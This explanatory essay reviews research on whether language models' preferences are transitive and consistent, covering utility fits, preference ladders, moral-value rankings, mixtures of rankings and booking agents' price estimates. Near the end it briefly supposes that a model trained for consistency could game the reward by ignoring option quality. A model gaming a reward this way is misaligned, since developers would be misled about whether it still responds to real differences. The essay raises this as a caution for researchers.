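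*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reported that language models' choices are surprisingly consistent. The researchers had models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 510, which covered 30 categories such as personal finances and world politics. They then estimated a utility for each outcome with a Thurstonian model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but assumes the noise follows a bell curve. They concluded that the models' preferences were transitive, that a utility function described them well, and that larger models were more consistent.

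A fit of this kind returns a ranking whatever the answers are, as the Bradley–Terry fit did for the 20 voters. A better test is whether the utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models with four kinds of outcome: government policies, lives saved in different religious groups, lives saved in different countries, and lives saved in different animal species. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each.

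This accuracy doesn't determine how many cycles there are. Suppose each choice goes against the fitted ranking with a probability of 5.6%, independently of the others. If x, y and z are ranked in that order, the three choices between them form a cycle when only the choice between x and z goes against the ranking, or when only that choice agrees with it. That happens about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that chooses at random. But if the model only reverses pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and no option is in more than one reversed pair, there are no cycles. Zhou and Ackerman report that their models also passed direct checks of transitivity.

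They mainly wanted to know whether a model would work harder for an outcome it prefers. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. For each model, they compared texts written for outcomes in the top third of its own ranking with texts written for outcomes in the bottom third. Other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the promise.

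| Comparison | How often the first text won | Clear effects, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could therefore write better when told to, and the judges could see the difference, but promising a preferred outcome had no clear effect. Promising to fund something harmful did make the texts worse.

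This result matters for money pumps because a trader needs an agent that will give something up to get what it prefers. But the experiment measured effort, while a trader offering a swap asks only for a choice, which is closer to answering the original questionnaire than to writing a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman also mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. So a model that won't work harder for an outcome might still accept a trade for it.

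### What happens when one option gets better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit utilities to a fixed set of outcomes. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The study described in *Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from MINT Lab, used outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Each outcome became the middle rung of a seven-rung ladder, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. In one example from the slides, the middle rung is a person who is happy for ten minutes. On the lowest rung the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the highest a happiness more intense than any before. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised 35 of them, and GPT-5.5 checked whether the rungs were in the right order. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

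The models then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, such as one about an alligator being saved from death. Each comparison took 20 trials, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one rung to the next.

A fall can imply a cycle. Let A be the person who is happy and A+ the same person on a higher rung. When models compared two rungs directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Suppose a model picks A over the alligator in 60% of trials but picks A+ over the alligator in only 40%. The model then prefers A+ to A, A to the alligator, and the alligator to A+.

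If the win rate falls from 90% to 80% instead, there is no cycle, because the language model still prefers both versions to the alligator. But the fall conflicts with the mixture model. If the language model always picks A+ over A, every ranking it might draw puts A+ above A. Any ranking that puts A above the alligator therefore puts A+ above it too, so A+ must win at least as often as A. The share of curves that fail also counts many milder inconsistencies, so it is only an upper limit on the share with a cycle of this kind.

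The next table shows the share of curves that passed, for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

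The average pass rate over all 16 versions tested was 59.5%. A curve fails if the win rate falls at even one of its six steps. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, this pass rate would mean that the win rate fell at only about one step in twelve.

Consistency did not grow with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of curves without reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that larger models are more consistent, though it comes from a different test. A model can have no cycles among a fixed set of outcomes and still respond erratically when one of them improves. Ajayi and colleagues also note that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

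The pass rate is an imperfect measure of consistency because a flat curve also passes. A model that always picked the first option would produce a 50% win rate on every rung and pass every curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves showed a significant trend, the lowest of all 16 versions. A flat curve may be sensible, since someone could prefer saving a life to any amount of brief happiness. But reasoning also lowered the share of curves with a significant trend in all three sizes of GPT-5.4, by 9 to 12 percentage points. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from choices that depend less on the rung.

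The order of the options may explain some of the falls in win rate. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the ten repeats in each order add little information. A win rate of 50% may mean that the model picked a different option in each order. In that case, a fall from 100% to 50% would be an order effect, like those that accompanied most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles as a judge.

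As with people, forcing a choice can also make a missing preference look like a cycle. An agent with no preference between Thornley's Fabergé egg and the wedding album may pick the egg, then pick the album when we add a dollar to the egg. Letting models answer "no preference" could show how many of the falls come from missing preferences.

Two further findings are weaker than they look. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to conflicting values in the training text, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom. GLM-4.5 Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues scored this version from its exact probabilities instead of counting answers, so even a tiny fall was enough to fail a curve.

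### Moral choices, one set at a time

Tversky's gambles produced few inconsistencies in language models. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave these gambles and two newer sets to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They collected 60,000 choices and calculated 600 Bayes factors, which compared transitive models of choice with one that allows any pattern of choices. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 cases, all in versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. But they pooled the two orders in which each pair appeared, so a language model that always picked the first gamble would have split evenly on every pair and counted as transitive.

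In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) treated the two orders separately. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick on seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each question described two violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, and asked which was morally worse.

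Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote a complete set of violations at each of six levels of severity and showed every pair in both orders, which gives 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability that the model gave to "1" and to "2" as its next word instead of asking each question many times, so the figures contain no sampling error. This method works only if the model answers immediately, so they turned reasoning off throughout.

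| Condition on the 21 probabilities | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with every pair (weak stochastic transitivity) | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with every pair, with a probability of at least 90% each time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings can produce the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The other 24 sets don't show that the models chose at random. There are 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 questions with two options each, and only 5,040 of them follow a ranking. A model that flipped coins would therefore follow a ranking in about one set in 400, so the 36 sets that did are strong evidence of some order. But each of the other 24 contains at least one cycle among three principles, unless a pair was exactly tied. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

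The rankings often depended on which violation came first. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or the set of inconsistencies. At one level of severity, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst in one order and the second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles also moved from one end of the ranking to the other. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that chose mainly by position would produce this pattern, with a consistent ranking in one order and its reverse in the other. So even some of the 36 consistent sets may not reflect a view about the principles.

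When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models looked consistent. Their averages met the first condition and the mixture condition, and physical care ranked first and loyalty last in all four. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders can hide a violation of the triangle inequality. Suppose that in one order a model picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90%, and x over z 60%. Then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1. Suppose that in the reversed order the percentages are 10%, 10% and 40%, which violate the same inequality with x and z swapped. The averages are all 50%, which a mixture of rankings can produce. Averaging can't create a violation when neither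 order has one, because an average of two mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings.

Averaging can, however, break weak stochastic transitivity. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set of probabilities follows the ranking x, y, z, with 90% for x over y, 60% for y over z and 90% for x over z. Another follows y, z, x, with 20%, 90% and 0% for the same pairs. Each set is consistent, but their averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. A majority vote can create a cycle in much the same way.

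The four models may also have agreed because they responded to how bad each act was rather than to the principle behind it. People had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty at every level. This possibility doesn't affect the consistency tests, which need only the 21 probabilities.

### Several rankings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a language model behaves like a parliament. Its answers may come from several rankings, each internally consistent, because it learned from text by millions of people with different values.

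Seven open-weight models compared 50 items, two at a time, in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models saw four wordings of each question and each pair in both orders.

They first tested a simple alternative, that the model has one ranking and every item gets the same kind of random noise. Under that assumption, if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, then x's win rate against z must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is much stricter than the weak version. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated it by more than chance would explain, and significant violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

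Some of these violations are cycles. The model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Other violations may be consistent with a single ranking. Suppose y is always worth 1 and z always 0, while x is worth 2 on average but varies so much that it beats y only 60% of the time and z 69%. Since y always beats z, strong stochastic transitivity would require x to always beat z too. Yet the majority choices and the average values both rank the items x, y, z. A violation therefore rules out a single ranking with equal noise on every item, but not one with more noise on some items than others.

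Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture first draws one of the five sets of scores. With some probability α it then flips a coin, and otherwise it follows those scores, so that x wins with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

Adding parameters nearly always improves a model's fit to the data used to estimate them, so the researchers held out all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single set of scores did. The largest gains were on half-lives and the runaway car.

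The number of rankings needed to describe the answers varied widely. For the runaway car, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, and it favoured children and pregnant women. Describing the human answers took the equivalent of 2.6 equally weighted rankings. The ranking with the most weight (59%) resembled Gemma's, and another (26%) favoured high-status people, such as doctors and executives. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the number was 4.9, but that is close to the limit of five, and in simulated data the method recovered five rankings less reliably than four. A mixture of rankings may be a poor description of that model.

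The rankings don't necessarily express values either. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. This is a persistent confusion about one city rather than a difference in moral outlook, but the mixture represents it in the same way as a disagreement about whom to save.

### Do the two studies of mixtures conflict?

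Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, while Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predict a model's choices best. These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the two papers use the term "random utility model" differently. Wasson and colleagues use it to mean that the utilities can vary in any way, which allows every mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues use it to mean one fixed set of scores with independent noise, so the hypothesis they reject is much narrower than the one Wasson and colleagues tested.

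The mixture of Bradley–Terry models is a special case of the general model. A single Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to drawing rankings at random with suitable probabilities. The same is true of a coin flip, so any combination of Bradley–Terry models and coin flips is also a mixture of rankings. If a set of choices fails the test that Wasson and colleagues used, no mixture of Bradley–Terry models, however large, can reproduce it exactly.

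But a mixture of rankings can predict choices well without fitting them exactly. Jim's second adviser, who chose x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90%, and x over z 70%, fails Wasson and colleagues' test. Yet the closest mixture gives 87%, 87% and 73%, which is off by about 3 percentage points for each pair. The best single set of Bradley–Terry scores gives about 73%, 73% and 87%, which is off by about 17 points for each.

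The two studies also used different data. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. Pooling can make choices look like a mixture, as it did for Gemini, so some of their rankings may reflect a wording or an order more than a point of view. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, with fewer options and mostly different models.

These models' choices seem to vary in a structured way that a few rankings can describe approximately but not exactly. Neither study can show whether a model ever has a whole cycle at one time, because choice probabilities alone cannot distinguish a fixed cycle with frequent mistakes from a switch between rankings. Birnbaum's true-and-error method could help if a researcher asked a model about all three pairs twice within one conversation.

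### Estimating what a user would pay

An agent that books flights or hotels has to act on its user's preferences. In one common design, a language model turns the user's description of what she wants into numbers, and the agent then picks the option with the highest score. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether those numbers were consistent with each other.

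They asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. They also gave two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If both answers come from one utility function, the two answers must agree.

As an invented example, suppose flight X costs $250 and flight Y costs $200, and the model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for X and $260 for Y. By these estimates, X is worth $50 more than its price and Y $60 more, so Y is the better offer by $10. But when the model compares the two offers directly, it estimates that Y would have to be $15 cheaper to match X, which makes X the better offer by $15.

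The researchers tried this on six models in nine cases each, with three descriptions of the user for each of flights, apartments and hotels. They asked every question 15 times and averaged the answers. For five models, no set of dollar values could reproduce the averages in any of the nine cases. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set could reproduce them in four of the cases.

For flights and apartments, the best-fitting values typically missed the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the price. For hotels, the error was 19% to 45%, but the hotel questions were structured differently, which may explain the gap. Each model's answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5%.

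Ford and colleagues also tested whether differences add up. They compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers along a path through a third. The models often failed this test too, but the preferred offer clearly reversed in at most 4 of 96 comparisons. So the models' estimates are seldom cyclic in this sense, and most of the reversals came from changing the kind of question.

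A developer choosing a model for consistency should compare the size of the errors, not the number of failed tests. On the paths, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 69% of tests and Qwen only 6%, yet Qwen's error on hotels was more than twice as large as Claude's. Qwen probably failed fewer tests because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever she has already spent. A traveller on a tight budget could violate this assumption without being inconsistent. But a system that adds up dollar estimates makes the same assumption, so the result is a valid reason for caution about such systems.

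People show the same disagreement between pricing and choosing, and the preference-reversal experiments turned it into a small money pump. A booking agent could lose money in a similar way even without a hostile trader. Suppose it books Y because Y has the higher estimated value, later compares Y directly with X and switches to X, then recalculates the values and switches back, paying a change fee each time. If an agent's comparisons form a cycle and it compares each new search result with its current favourite, its final choice also depends on the order of the list, which a seller may control. Ford and colleagues did not test agents that make bookings, so these losses are only a possibility.

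### Making a model consistent, or making it safe to use

None of these studies tested a remedy on an agent that trades, buys or books. Ajayi and colleagues tested reasoning, but on choices between statements, where it helped five of the six models and hurt GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Reasoning step by step also doubled the number of cycles when GPT-4-Turbo judged other models' answers, so a developer should measure its effect on the task at hand.

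Consistency training would go further and reward a model for making consistent choices. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that their ladders could supply the reward, but leave this to future work. If the model were rewarded for curves that never fall, it could earn the full reward by ignoring the rungs altogether, since a flat curve never falls. A developer would at least have to check that the model still responds to large improvements.

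A consistent ranking can also be bad. Zhou and Ackerman point out that models' measured preferences often include some that nobody intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Training for consistency alone could turn an occasional bias into a reliable one. The developer would first have to decide what the ranking should be, so the training would mainly be about values.

Wasson and colleagues think the right target depends on how the model is used. Where a strict protocol applies, it may be best for the model to follow one ranking almost every time. A model that serves people with many moral views might instead hold several rankings, and developers can then use the mixture condition to check that it does.

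An agent with several rankings is safest if it keeps to one of them for the whole task. Suppose a model has three rankings, each with a chance of 1/3, whose majorities form a cycle, and a trader offers it three swaps around that cycle, each for a tiny fee. If the model draws a new ranking for every offer, it accepts all three swaps with probability 8/27, about 30%. If it draws one ranking at the start and keeps it, it will refuse at least one swap, because no single ranking agrees with the whole cycle. A booking agent, for example, could rank its shortlist once, save the ranking and follow it. This is called resolute choice, and it may be easier for software with a written record than for a person who has to resist temptation. Chawla and colleagues hope their method will help developers identify and control a model's rankings, but so far they have only used it to predict answers.

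The agent could also refer conflicts to the user. Ford and colleagues advise developers to check a model's estimates against real human judgments where possible. The agent could run each important comparison through the model in both orders and both forms, and ask the user only when the answers disagree. If it asked only about the clear reversals, it would ask at most about one question for every eight comparisons, judging by their figures. Asking the user seems the best remedy for a large purchase, because inconsistent answers suggest that the model cannot reliably predict what the user wants, and a consistent guess could still be wrong. For small purchases, the questions might be more trouble for the user than the mistakes.

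A simple experiment could test all these remedies directly. Researchers could give a booking agent three offers that it ranks in a cycle, charge a fee each time it switches, and record how much it spends before it stops. They could then repeat the test with reasoning, with a saved ranking, and with permission to ask the user, and compare the fees and the user's satisfaction with the final booking.
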